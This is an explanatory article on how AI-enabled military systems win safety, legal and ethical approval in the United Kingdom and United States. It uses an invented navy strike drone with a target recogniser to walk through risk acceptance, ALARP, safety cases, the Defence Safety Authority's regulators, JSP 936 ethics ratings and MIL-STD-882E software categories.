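# Safety approval of AI-enabled military systems when several authorities share responsibility

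## What does it mean to approve a military system that contains AI?

Armed forces do not normally put a new weapon, vehicle or aircraft into use until someone with the right authority has agreed that it is safe enough. Complicated systems need agreement from several bodies, each responsible for one part of the system or one type of danger. A safety authority is any body whose agreement on safety is required before a system's owners may test, field or change it. These arrangements developed around machinery, explosives and hand-written software, but designers now put artificial intelligence (AI) into the same systems. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) defines AI broadly as machines that do tasks normally requiring human intelligence, particularly machines that learn the task from data. Learning strains the old arrangements because no engineer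 wrote down what the learned part will do.

As an invented example, a navy wants a small uncrewed aircraft that it can launch from a ship against fast attack boats. One company supplies the airframe, with its engine, autopilot and navigation. Another supplies the warhead and the fuze, which arms the explosive and sets it off at the right moment. A third writes the control software, which includes a target recogniser, a trained model that searches pictures from the aircraft's camera and marks objects that look like attack boats. A sailor on the ship checks the marked picture and orders the attack or calls it off. If the search finds nothing, the aircraft flies back and the crew recovers it with the warhead still on board.

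### Safety, law, security and effectiveness

Weapons are meant to do damage, so "safe" needs a careful definition. The usual American one comes from the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard known to engineers as MIL-STD-882E. It centers on mishaps, which are events that cause *unintentional* death, injury, or damage to equipment or the environment. A warhead exploding in a ship's own magazine is a mishap, and so is an attack on a fishing boat that the software mistook for an attack boat, but sinking an actual attack boat is not. The standard requires engineers to consider harm to the public as well as to their own side. Pentagon officials DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E* that a September 2023 amendment also incorporated the department's work on reducing civilian harm.

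Lawyers consider whether the weapon and its planned use comply with the law of armed conflict, and the UK Ministry of Defence requires project teams to seek legal advice from the beginning. Security specialists look for ways an enemy could interfere with the system. Testers and users assess whether it works. A recogniser that finds one attack boat in ten and never marks anything else may be safe and lawful, but it would miss too many boats to be worth buying.

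These separate questions often depend on the same facts. In the fishing boat example, a safety engineer treats the wrong label as a possible cause of unintended deaths, while a lawyer wants to know whether the crew can still tell civilians from combatants. A security specialist would ask whether somebody had tampered with the training pictures. The ministry warns that such "poisoning" can make a system behave unsafely, and it wants the safety paperwork to cover security risks of this kind too. Several reviewers may therefore need evidence about the same model, though each signs for something different.

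### Hazard, risk and risk acceptance

In the American standard, a hazard is a condition that could lead to a mishap. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023), a conference talk by a US Navy safety engineer speaking in a personal capacity, described the chain from causal factor to hazard to mishap to effect. Green's causal factors for trained models include wrong labels, training data that lack unusual scenarios, and deception by an enemy once the system is in service. For the example aircraft, the training pictures might contain few fishing boats with tall radar masts (causal factor), so the recogniser tends to mark such boats as targets (hazard). The sailor trusts the mark, the aircraft attacks a fishing boat (mishap), and the boat's crew dies (effect).

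Risk combines how bad the mishap would be with how likely it is. The US Department of Defense puts the two together in a matrix:

| Likelihood | Catastrophic (e.g. a death, or a loss of $10 million or more) | Critical (e.g. permanent partial disability) | Marginal (e.g. an injury costing a work day) | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
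| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (generally under one in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A hazard that could kill somebody stays at "Medium" or above unless designers remove it altogether, and training, warnings and protective clothing don't count as removal. The standard ranks designing the hazard out first, followed by changing the design to reduce it, adding a protective device, adding a warning, and finally procedures and training. Picking the row for the recogniser is difficult because somebody has to estimate how often it will mislabel a boat in real use, which tests can only partly reveal.

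Some risk always remains, and a named person has to take it on, which is called risk acceptance. Under the American standard, this must happen before anyone exposes people, equipment or the environment to a known hazard. For Serious and High risks, a user representative of equal rank to the person accepting the risk must also concur. Similarly, under the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 4* (2026), commanders and managers must pass upwards any risk that exceeds their own authority, including reasonably foreseeable risks to life. Because the decision is personal, it doesn't simply carry over to a successor. In military flying, under the Military Aviation Authority's *RA1210*, an officer who takes over responsibility for risk to life should review every existing risk of that kind and be personally content with it.

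### "As low as reasonably practicable"

Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, British law requires people to reduce a risk "so far as is reasonably practicable" before accepting it. Safety specialists more often say "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats the two phrases as interchangeable outside formal legal drafting (*ALARP "at a glance"*). The armed forces mostly say ALARP, and according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 3* (2026), both terms rest on the same idea of what is reasonably practicable.

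The idea goes back to a 1949 judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, in which Lord Justice Asquith weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. The owner escapes the duty only by showing a "gross disproportion" between them, the risk being insignificant compared to the sacrifice. This test is stricter than an ordinary cost-benefit comparison. Suppose a second sensor in the fuze would cost the navy £1 million and prevent accidents that the navy values at £700,000. An ordinary comparison would reject the sensor, but under the rule as HSE explains it, the navy would very probably have to fit it, because £1 million is hardly grossly more than £700,000.

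The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 5* (2026) also requires those in control of a defence activity to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) *and tolerable*. A risk can be ALARP and still be too high to accept. Those in control have the authority to pause or stop the activity when the risk no longer meets both conditions.

The American wording leaves more to the official's judgment. The US Department of Defense wants risk reduced to the lowest acceptable level within the limits of cost, schedule and performance, and it defines acceptable risk as whatever the proper authority is willing to accept without further measures. On paper, at least, an American official who is willing to accept the remaining risk can stop reducing it without the justification a British duty-holder would have to give.

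### The safety case, and what exactly it covers

In Britain this is usually done through a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry, taken from its own defence standard, defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, for why a system is safe when used for a particular purpose in particular surroundings. For the example aircraft, the safety case would include the claim that the warhead cannot explode close to the ship, together with the fuze drawings, test results and analysis that support it. It would also need claims and supporting evidence for the recogniser, which are harder to produce. The American standard requires a running log that records, for each hazard, the risk assessments, the measures taken, the proof that they worked, and the acceptance of the risk.

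A safety authority approves a specific configuration, meaning the exact combination of hardware, software, model version and settings, for a stated use in stated conditions. The US Department of Defense defines event risk as the risk of a hazard for a specified hardware and software configuration during a particular event, such as a test, a demonstration or fielding. One system may need several assessments and acceptances of event risk over its life. Permission to fly the example aircraft over an empty range with a dummy warhead would not cover carrying a live one near a shipping lane.

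Safety evidence comes from the version that engineers tested, and a small change to the system can make that evidence stop applying. With a trained model, the change may not involve the software. If the airframe company fits a cheaper camera, the recogniser receives images unlike those it was trained on, and its error rate may change even though the code is the same. The UK Ministry of Defence therefore wants training data from sensors with the same characteristics as those on the real system, and it requires teams to analyse the differences whenever they demonstrate a model on equipment other than the final version. New software versions raise the same problem more often.

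### Trained models, fixed and adaptive

Engineers who write conventional software start from requirements and can, in principle, show which piece of code meets which requirement. Developers of a trained model instead collect examples, here thousands of pictures with the attack boats labelled, and run an algorithm that adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's output matches the labels well enough. They check progress on separate test data. The ministry also requires verification data so that a separate team can check the result independently.

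Training produces a long list of weights used in simple arithmetic. The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from the US civil aviation regulator, the FAA, notes that this breaks the links from high-level requirements down to the implementation. For example, nobody can point to the weights that satisfy "do not mark fishing boats". The ministry instead has the team show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the requirement.

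A fixed model, which the FAA calls "learned" AI, stops changing when training ends. Its developers can retrain it on pictures gathered in service, but the new version needs its own safety work. An adaptive system, which the FAA calls "learning" AI, keeps changing its behaviour while in use. Nobody can check its future versions in advance, so the safety argument would have to cover the learning process itself. The FAA regards that as a matter for research.

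The British Military Aviation Authority takes a similar position. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), it recommends that early uses of machine learning rely on fixed models, and that designers consider adding a safety monitor, a conventionally built component that keeps the overall behaviour within bounds. It expects adaptive systems with safety-related functions to face significant certification difficulties until engineers better understand how to assure them. Whether a system changes in use is a design choice, and a developer who wants approval soon will probably choose against it. Green is therefore too sweeping in listing learning and change during operation among the general challenges of AI systems.

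The Military Aviation Authority also wants the fixed model kept inside a defined *operational design domain*. The UK Ministry of Defence describes the approved domain as the environment in which the AI has been shown to perform acceptably. For the recogniser, this might be daylight, visibility over five kilometres, moderate seas, a camera height of 200 to 800 metres, and a listed set of boat types. The team must show that the model works throughout the domain, including at its edges, and that behaviour remains safe when conditions fall outside it. Someone then has to monitor whether real conditions still match the domain. Fog will take the aircraft outside it, and an enemy may do so deliberately by repainting a boat. A civilian product bought for military use starts with a mismatch between its domain and the conditions of military use, which the ministry requires buyers to identify and test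 for.

### Where the AI sits

In the example aircraft, the trained model is in the target recogniser, but designers can put one almost anywhere. Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, argue that reviewers should look at individual functions, since designers can add autonomy to virtually any weapon. They also distinguish autonomy from AI. An anti-personnel mine, for example, acts without human involvement but contains no AI.

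A navigation model might match the ground below to stored images when an enemy jams the satellite signal. Target recognition is already common. Green describes an American ground surveillance system, G-BOSS, whose trained models detect people and vehicles in video and follow them from frame to frame. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that automatic target recognition and navigation aids are routine in Ukraine. A model in a fuze could use radar echoes to work out the best instant to detonate. An error of a few thousandths of a second, or a false echo near the launching ship, would then matter a great deal. Decision-support software, which proposes courses of action or allocates tasks to crewed and uncrewed units, is furthest removed from the explosion.

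However, a component's distance from the explosion is a poor guide to the harm it can cause. Conn and colleagues point out that a decision aid may fall outside every definition of an autonomous weapon, because humans remain in charge, and still lead to many more civilian deaths. CSIS goes further, arguing that command software able to select and engage targets by itself should count as an autonomous weapon in its own right. That would bring software that carries no warhead into the approval process.

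### How the work divides

Responsibility for the example aircraft splits between programmes, between domain regulators and between buying routes, all at the same time.

A programme is the team and budget that develops, buys and supports a system. Here the airframe, the warhead and the control software may each have their own programme, with separate contracts and separate safety evidence. Problems tend to arise where the parts interact. For example, the software team might add a sensible precaution that makes the aircraft break off and return to the ship if the recogniser's confidence drops during the final dive. But the warhead team designed its fuze to arm at the start of the dive, on the assumption that a diving aircraft never returns. The aircraft would then bring an armed warhead back to the ship, even though each company had met its specification. The US Department of Defense cautions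 against measures that suit one discipline but create hazards in another. Conn and colleagues add that in such linked systems an error in one component can set off others, and that the causes are hard to trace afterwards.

Domain regulators are the safety authorities for particular fields. One covers flight, another shipboard activity and another explosives. A land regulator may also have an interest if the aircraft travels to port by lorry. Reviewers of autonomy, law and cyber security work alongside them. The armed aircraft landing on a deck concerns at least three of these bodies, and each could reasonably assume that another had reviewed the landing.

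A buying route is the set of procurement rules that a purchase follows. The navy might buy the airframe as a standard major programme, take the warhead from existing stock, and get the control software through a software-only route built for frequent releases. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* describes Britain's recent move to a segmented procurement model, in which different kinds of purchase follow different tracks. The routes run at different speeds and require different paperwork at different times. When explosives specialists finish assessing the warhead, their assessment may therefore assume control software that is two versions out of date.

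## Who approves such a system in the United Kingdom?

Several British officials and bodies share responsibility for approving a weapon like the example aircraft. A chain of commanders accepts the danger of operating it and follows rules that an internal regulator writes and enforces. Other officials decide whether the AI inside it is ethically acceptable, using a different document with its own risk levels. The safety arrangements changed most recently, when the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Safety Function Operating Model* (2026) replaced a 2024 version on 1 September.

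### From the Secretary of State to the duty holder

The Secretary of State for Defence is accountable to Parliament for safety, and appoints the Permanent Secretary, the ministry's top civil servant, to oversee how the ministry manages it. Below them, the leaders of the four Defence Areas are each accountable for the safety of their Area's activities.

| Defence Area | Leader | Part in the example |
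|---|---|---|
| Armed Forces | Chief of the Defence Staff | The navy flies the aircraft |
| National Armaments Director Group | National Armaments Director | The programme buys and supports it |
| Department of State | Permanent Secretary | Officials write the safety and AI policies |
| Defence Nuclear Enterprise | Chief of Defence Nuclear | None |

The Permanent Secretary therefore oversees the whole arrangement and also leads one of the Areas within it.

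Two Areas share responsibility for the aircraft. Suppose crews discover that the fuze can arm before an aborted dive, so that a live warhead returns to the ship. Navy personnel face the danger, but the National Armaments Director Group holds the contract with the fuze company. The Ministry of Defence expects the two sides to settle such problems at the lowest practical level and from existing budgets. If that does not make the risk ALARP and tolerable, they must pass it upwards without waiting to look for money locally. Poor work by a contractor counts as a safety risk for this purpose if it endangers personnel. The ministry's executive committee then decides whether to move money between priorities. The Defence Safety Committee, which the Permanent Secretary chairs, can question the Area leaders but cannot fund or order a repair.

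For high-risk activities, the ministry can add a stricter four-level scheme called duty holding, which makes named people responsible for a risk and gives them the authority and resources to manage it.

| Level | Who holds it | Possible holder for the example aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Duty Holder | A senior leader, by virtue of the post | Chief of the Defence Staff |
| Senior Duty Holder | The head of a military command, a portfolio lead or an equivalent | First Sea Lord |
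| Operating Duty Holder | A senior manager who oversees the activity | An admiral in charge of naval flying |
| Delivery Duty Holder | The person who supervises the activity day to day | The commander of the unit that flies the aircraft |

Everyone appointed below the Executive Duty Holder accepts the appointment in writing. The Senior Duty Holder is personally responsible for ensuring that safe working arrangements exist and have enough money and people.

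Duty holders answer for a particular activity, so range trials and live launches from a frigate could each have their own.

If an Area cannot make a risk ALARP and tolerable, or if the risk is a societal risk or a material risk to life, the Area's leader must normally take it to the Secretary of State. When time is too short, a direct subordinate can go straight to the minister. Meanwhile the activity should stop, unless there is an overwhelming operational need that ministers have endorsed beforehand. A ship's captain therefore can't decide on the day that the fighting is urgent enough to carry on. How often the rule will affect armed aircraft depends on the word "material", for which the ministry gives no figure. Practically every weapon carries some risk to life, yet under the same operating model the head of the Area or of the military command should normally make the final decision about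 risk.

### The Defence Safety Authority

The Ministry of Defence relies on three layers of safety checks, which its *JSP 815 Element 12* (2026) calls lines of defence. First, the people who run an activity check their own work. They know the job but may lack independence. Safety specialists elsewhere in the same Area then check them, although both are in the same chain of management. The Defence Safety Authority provides the third, independent check. It also writes and enforces the military's own safety regulations and investigates serious accidents.

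The Authority sits outside what the Ministry of Defence calls the Safety Function. The Function's central staff work under the Director of Defence Safety and Support. They write safety policy, test whether the Areas apply it, and advise the Investment Approvals Committee, which scrutinises major spending, on the safety of purchases. If the Authority belonged to the Function, its inspectors would sometimes be judging the results of their colleagues' advice. The ministry keeps the Authority out of day-to-day safety management and risk policy to protect its independence. The Secretary of State's policy also requires the people who regulate defence activities to be organisationally separate from those who carry them out, according to the Defence Safety Authority's *About us*.

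The Secretary of State issues the charter that gives the Authority its powers. Its Director General can go directly to the Secretary of State when normal processes fail to deal with a safety concern, and must keep the Permanent Secretary informed. The Director General is only an independent adviser on the Defence Safety Committee, which keeps the regulator separate from the leaders it regulates.

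The Authority is, however, part of the ministry. A unit that objects to enforcement action can appeal through its chain of command, up to the Secretary of State. If the Areas or the policy staff object to a proposed regulation, the dispute goes to the Permanent Secretary, who may take it to the Defence Safety Committee and then to ministers. The final decision can therefore be made by a minister who is also responsible for the navy's readiness to fight. Two regulators from outside the ministry, the Health and Safety Executive and the Office for Nuclear Regulation, can also inspect and investigate.

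The Authority's regulations are mandatory. Many of them exist because Parliament has exempted the armed forces from part of a safety law, or allowed them to apply it differently. In those cases the Ministry of Defence still aims for results as good as the law would produce, so far as is reasonably practicable, and the Authority's regulations set the requirements that the law does not.

The Authority publishes codes of practice alongside the regulations. These describe an "acceptable means of compliance", a method that the regulator already recognises as satisfying the rule. A team that can satisfy the rule another way may propose an alternative means of compliance. A waiver or an exemption releases the team from all or part of the rule itself. The Authority, rather than the programme, manages all of these requests and tells the Director of Defence Safety and Support what it has issued. An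 exemption normally needs written authorisation from the Secretary of State.

The Defence Safety Authority's *The Defence Ordnance, Munitions and Explosives Safety Regulator (DOSR)* puts the burden of proof entirely on the regulated team, but leaves it some freedom over the method. Teams with trained models will probably need that freedom often, since they cannot trace each requirement into the code. For certified aircraft, the Military Aviation Authority wants the applicant to raise a Military Certification Review Item, which the two use to agree how to assure the AI.

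### The eight regulators

The Defence Safety Authority works through eight regulators, each with its own field.

| Regulator | What it controls | Likely interest in the example aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Military Aviation Authority | Military flying, including the design of aircraft and air traffic equipment | Airframe, engine, autopilot and flight |
| Defence Maritime Regulator | Ships that the ministry owns or operates, or that others operate for it | Launch, recovery and stowage on board |
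| Defence Ordnance, Munitions and Explosives Safety Regulator | Buying and using munitions and explosives, plus ranges, military lasers and directed energy weapons | Warhead, fuze and test range |
| Defence Land Safety Regulator | Land systems, transport, fuel and gas, and adventurous training | The lorry journey to port |
| Defence Fire Safety Regulator | Fire safety | Buildings that hold the aircraft and its fuel |
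| Defence Environmental Protection Regulator | Environmental protection | Pollution from trials and crashes |
| Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator | Defence nuclear activities | None |
| Defence Medical Services Regulator | Military healthcare | None |

The Defence Safety Authority's *DSA Standard 01* lists the same eight regulators. The contact list on the Authority's home page omits the environmental regulator, although the Authority still publishes that regulator's rules.

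None of the eight regulators specialises in AI, software or autonomy. Which of them examines a trained model depends on the vehicle that carries it. The Defence Safety Authority's *Defence Maritime Regulator (DMR)* counts a vessel as a ship whether or not it has a crew, so the maritime regulator would take the lead if the navy put the same target recogniser on an uncrewed boat. On a ground vehicle, the land regulator would lead, because it oversees the certification of land systems, according to the Defence Safety Authority's *Defence Land Safety Regulator (DLSR)*. The model might make the same errors on each vehicle, but teams would argue their cases to different specialists under different regulations.

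### Scrutiny in proportion to the risk to life

Aviation has the most developed approach to deciding how much technical scrutiny a system needs. Some military aircraft go through full certification. For uncrewed aircraft on the military register that do not, the Military Aviation Authority sets the level of scrutiny when it categorises the aircraft. It considers the technical design, the intended use and, above all, the risk to life for second and third parties, since there is no first party on board. Broadly, second parties are people who work around the aircraft, such as the deck crew, and third parties are the public.

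The regulator also accepts the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, a civil method from an international group of aviation authorities. Under this method, the danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft determines how much evidence the operator has to produce.

The example aircraft would get light scrutiny during an unarmed trial over empty sea. Scrutiny should increase once the aircraft launches from a deck with sailors on it, and again if its flight path crosses a busy shipping lane. A cheap drone then wouldn't need the same paperwork as an airliner-sized one, and the regulator could spend its limited time on flights where people could die.

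The category may not reflect what the target recogniser might do. The regulator's guidance on AI concerns components that influence an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. If the recogniser's mark steers the final dive, it plainly influences the flight path. If it only draws a box on the sailor's screen, and the sailor aims the aircraft by other means, the programme could argue that the recogniser falls outside the guidance. The regulator might then rate the aircraft as a modest flying risk without looking closely at the component most likely to select a fishing boat as a target. The programme would still have to address that danger in its safety case, and lawyers would still review the weapon, but only the officials responsible for ethics have an explicit duty to examine the AI itself.

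### Ethical approval under JSP 936

The UK Ministry of Defence's rules are in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which officials usually call JSP 936, after its Joint Service Publication number. The rules rest on five principles. Teams must consider a system's effects on people, make humans clearly responsible for it, make sure the people concerned understand it well enough, guard against bias and unintended harm, and show that it is reliable. At least two of these, preventing unintended harm and showing reliability, are also routine work for safety engineers.

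A project must carry out an ethical risk assessment at the start, and again when a material change in its scope or outputs alters the overall risk. The assessors combine the likelihood and impact of the risk into one rating, which determines who must approve the use.

| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Secretary, or ministers by exception |
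| Major | A body with oversight of all Defence, such as the Joint Requirements Oversight Committee or the Investment Approvals Committee |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation itself, which can delegate the decision |

A project's ethical rating can mean it needs more senior approval than its budget alone would require. For example, a cheap drone well below the ministry's financial thresholds may still have to go before a senior committee or a minister.

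The table applies to *residual* risk, the risk that remains when all the controls are in place and work as intended. In the example, the main control on a bad recogniser is the sailor who checks each mark. If the team assumes that the sailor catches nearly every mistake, it might rate the risk moderate, and the navy could approve the aircraft itself. If sailors under pressure tend to trust the mark, an accurate rating might be severe, and the Second Permanent Secretary would decide. The approver's rank therefore depends on an estimate of how well people supervise the weapon, and the team that wants approval may well make that estimate. Rating the risk before any controls would avoid this, but it would probably send almost every weapon to the top of the ministry, including those with excellent controls.

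The UK Ministry of Defence gives special attention to AI used for "kinetic effects" (physical force), which plainly includes choosing targets for a warhead, and to any novel or contentious use, whatever the project's cost. It wants such projects referred to its Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, which sets AI ethics policy, with notice to the Defence AI Centre, which gives technical guidance. The wording could mean that every AI weapon goes to the unit, or that a weapon goes there only when its rating is high enough for ownership at the top of the department. The ministry's later *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) doesn't settle this. It states that very senior sign-off "may be required" for AI that is inherently novel, higher risk or contentious.

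### The Responsible AI Senior Officer

Under JSP 936, each large budget-holding organisation in the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO). By October 2025, 17 bodies had nominated one, including the army, navy and air force, the main equipment-buying organisation and the ministry's science laboratory. The Defence Safety Authority also has a RAISO, who is responsible for the Authority's own use of AI and does not approve other organisations' weapons.

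A Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO) makes sure that the organisation has suitable processes, training and ways of escalating problems, but for the most part does not approve systems. The Ministry of Defence says that RAISOs do not develop, test or certify AI, and are not responsible for assuring a particular system or sending it into operation. Most risks stay with the project's Senior Responsible Owner, the official who answers for the whole programme. Owners of medium-risk and high-risk projects must inform their RAISO, although the approval table has no grades called medium or high.

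Each organisation's executive board must also send the Second Permanent Secretary an annual Statement of AI Ethical Assurance, with evidence that auditors can check. The 2025 report summarised the first statements and described the whole effort as at "a formative stage". Every statement mentioned the need for more suitably qualified staff. Many RAISOs had relied on experts who did the work alongside their normal jobs, and the larger organisations wanted dedicated teams.

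These statements are weak evidence about any single weapon, because each organisation is assessing itself and covers only its management of AI in general. A navy with an excellent annual statement could still have given one target recogniser the wrong rating. The ministry's summary also doesn't give figures for how many systems officials approved, referred to more senior officials or stopped.

The RAISO's role is most difficult when a system passes from its developers to its operators. The outgoing RAISO must ensure that the receiving organisation has proper lines of accountability, and the new RAISO must "understand and accept the risk of using the product". In the example, the buying organisation's officer would hand over to the navy's. This fits awkwardly with the ministry's later description of the post as "strategic and facilitative", because somebody who isn't responsible for assuring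 a system or putting it into operation will struggle to accept its risk in any meaningful sense. The most workable reading is that the navy's RAISO accepts that the navy can govern such a system responsibly, while the duty holders accept the danger to life from flying it. The two documents don't spell out that division. It will matter more as these transfers become more common, as the organisations expect, and some are setting up coordination groups to keep track of them.

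The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 also requires people to halt development or use when serious harm is under way, significant harm is imminent or the risk is catastrophic. A system in service that behaves outside acceptable bounds must be withdrawn until someone at the right level has reviewed it. The safety rules allow a dangerous activity to continue for an operational need that ministers have endorsed, but JSP 936's ethics rule has no matching exception. However, RAISOs must manage trade-offs between ethical risk and military need, so in a war the two rules might be applied more similarly than their wording suggests.

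### How current the ethics rules are

The ministry published version 1.1 of JSP 936 in November 2024 and promised a review at least every two years, which made one due by November 2026. No later version appears to be public. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, still cited version 1.1 as the British rule.

Part 2, the detailed guidance, exists in some form. *Supporting Resources*, from a set of discussion tools that the ministry's science laboratory helped to create, lists it as the Defence AI Ethical Risk Assessment Toolkit and notes that it is not available to the general public. Part 1 leaves the framework for rating ethical risk and spotting contentious uses to Part 2, so outsiders can see that a severe risk goes to the Second Permanent Secretary but have no official test for what makes a risk severe. The Defence AI Centre published an *AI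 Practitioner's Handbook* in 2026, which, according to the law firm Burges Salmon, shows suppliers how the ministry expects them to design AI and support it with evidence.

In *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (2026), Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow examined the requirements of JSP 936 Part 1 and identified eight areas of practical difficulty. These include managing evidence and the interaction between people and AI, according to a summary in PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. They concluded that the directive provides a foundation but that the ministry still needs better methods, guidance and organisation to apply it. The ministry took a broadly similar view when it published JSP 936, calling it an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools were still in development.

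The ministry's reorganisation has added another difficulty. JSP 936 gives its duties to "Top Level Budget" organisations, the older divisions of the ministry, while the 2026 operating model works through the four Defence Areas, so staff have to work out how the two correspond. More change is likely, since the ministry's leaders promised to develop its legal and ethical framework for AI in a June letter, the Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026). They also urged staff to adopt AI faster than the country's adversaries and announced a taskforce whose work includes swarms of AI-enabled uncrewed systems.

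### Where safety and ethics meet

These processes are most closely connected through the evidence they share. Under JSP 936, a team that finds a new hazard in its AI must report it to the engineers responsible for the safety of the whole system, and the safety case must cover risks specific to AI. The team must also analyse how tasks are divided between people and the machine, and the results are used in the ethical assessment, the safety case and the legal review. For the example aircraft, a single study of how well sailors check the recogniser's marks could provide evidence for all three.

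The Military Aviation Authority, a safety regulator, also asks about ethics when a trained model could affect an aircraft's airworthiness, for example in flight control. It wants the evidence to show that designers have considered the five ethical principles, though it focuses mostly on reliability.

Projects with a major ethical risk may go to the Investment Approvals Committee, which the Director of Defence Safety and Support advises on safety. Its members could therefore consider the recogniser's ethical rating and the aircraft's safety problems in the same meeting. Projects with a lower rating and a small budget might never reach the committee, so people at lower levels would have to consider the ethical and safety concerns together.

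At project level, one person may manage both safety and ethics. Large projects, and those with significant ethical risk, should have an Ethics Manager and a source of independent ethics assurance. The UK Ministry of Defence allows the Ethics Manager to hold another post and suggests that the safety or quality manager may be the best choice, if that person is competent and independent enough. The head of the organisation "or senior duty holder" is also involved in choosing the Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO), as are the operating and delivery duty holders. An officer accountable for the risk to life from an aircraft might therefore also be accountable for the responsible use of its AI.

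Combining the jobs has advantages. The safety manager already knows the hazards, one person can't assume that somebody else has checked the recogniser, and qualified staff are too scarce to fill two posts easily. But combining them also removes a second opinion. A commander who has already accepted the risk of flying the aircraft has a motive to believe that sailors supervise it well, and the ethical rating depends on that belief. The ministry requires an Ethics Manager with two roles to be independent but doesn't require this of a RAISO.

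When different people hold these roles, they can disagree. A delivery duty holder might be satisfied that the risk from the aircraft is ALARP and tolerable while those responsible for ethics rate it as severe. JSP 936 refers safety matters to the ministry's safety rules, but the 2026 operating model has no provision for AI, and neither document has a procedure for settling a dispute between a duty holder and a RAISO. Since the project needs both agreements, the aircraft would presumably stay on the ground until the Second Permanent Secretary had decided, even if every safety regulator was satisfied.

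## Who approves such a system in the United States?

The United States has no single military safety regulator like Britain's Defence Safety Authority. The Army, Navy and Air Force run their own airworthiness offices and weapon safety boards, and senior officials in the Pentagon add further reviews. (The Pentagon has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, so recent documents carry either name.) If the US Navy bought the example aircraft, the programme would deal with most of these people:

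| Approval | Who decides | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | The programme manager, or someone more senior if the risk is high | Hazard log, software analysis, safety tests |
| Airworthiness | Engineers at the Naval Air Systems Command | Design data, ground tests, flights within set limits |
| Fuze and explosives safety | Navy review boards | Fuze design, arming tests, handling procedures |
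| Legal review | Navy lawyers | Intended use, expected accuracy and effects |
| Cyber authorisation | An authorising official | Security plan, independent assessment |
| Operational testing | Navy testers, with Pentagon oversight for selected programmes | Trials by ordinary crews in realistic conditions |
| Senior autonomy review | Three senior Pentagon officials | Results of most of the work above |

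The last row applies only to certain autonomous weapons. Whether the example aircraft is one of them depends on what exactly the sailor does.

### System safety

Under MIL-STD-882E, the American system safety standard, engineers rate each risk from Low to High, and Pentagon engineering policy sets who can accept each level. A programme manager can accept Low and Medium risks. Serious risks go to the programme executive officer, who oversees a family of programmes, and High risks go to the service's acquisition executive, usually an assistant secretary. The Pentagon began replacing programme executive officers with "portfolio acquisition executives" in late 2025, and the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) created a portfolio manager for uncrewed systems.

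All of these officials work in acquisition. A British duty holder usually commands the people who will work near the weapon, whereas the American acquisition executive may never meet them. This is one reason a user representative has to concur before the higher risks are accepted.

For hardware, engineers can often estimate how likely a failure is from past failures. New software has no such history, so MIL-STD-882E uses a *software control category*, which describes how much the software can do before anyone or anything else can stop it. Engineers combine the category with the severity of the worst possible mishap to find out how much checking the software needs. Here is how that might work for the target recogniser, where the worst mishap is a death:

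| Category | What the software can do | A recogniser in this category | Checking required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Control dangerous hardware with no chance of intervention | Picks a boat and steers the dive, and nobody can call it off | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety tests |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Control dangerous hardware, but leave time for an independent safeguard | Picks a boat, and a separate safeguard can still abort | The same as category 1 |
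| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issue commands that somebody must complete, or inform critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | Marks a boat, a separate radar check must agree, and the sailor must order the attack | As above, without the code analysis |
| 4. Influential | Supply safety-related information that nobody has to act on to avoid a mishap | Suggests which areas to search | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety tests |
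| 5. No safety impact | Nothing that affects safety | Sorts old footage for training | None |

If the sailor is the only safeguard against attacking a fishing boat, it will be hard to qualify the aircraft for category 3, which requires several independent safeguards. Adding the radar check might cost the programme less than the extra analysis.

Code analysis is also a poor fit for a trained model. The code that runs a recogniser is fairly short and ordinary, and most of the recogniser's mistakes come from the weights. If a team doesn't finish the most demanding level of work, the programme must record a High risk, and its manager then either pays to finish the work or asks for formal acceptance of the risk. Under a strict reading, every category 1 recogniser would go to the acquisition executive for acceptance, but teams will probably agree substitute tasks with their safety specialists,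 such as checks on the training data.

The latest amendment on record, from September 2023, left the standard at version E, which Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons requires the services to follow.

### Permission to fly

The services require airworthiness approval for uncrewed aircraft as well as crewed ones. In the Navy, engineers at the Naval Air Systems Command issue a flight clearance, which specifies the aircraft's configuration and sets limits on factors such as speed, altitude and weight. The Air Force's technical airworthiness authority can grant a full type certificate or a more limited flight release, and the Army issues an airworthiness release. Engineers in all three services can draw on the same Pentagon handbook of criteria, MIL-HDBK-516, which they tailor to each aircraft.

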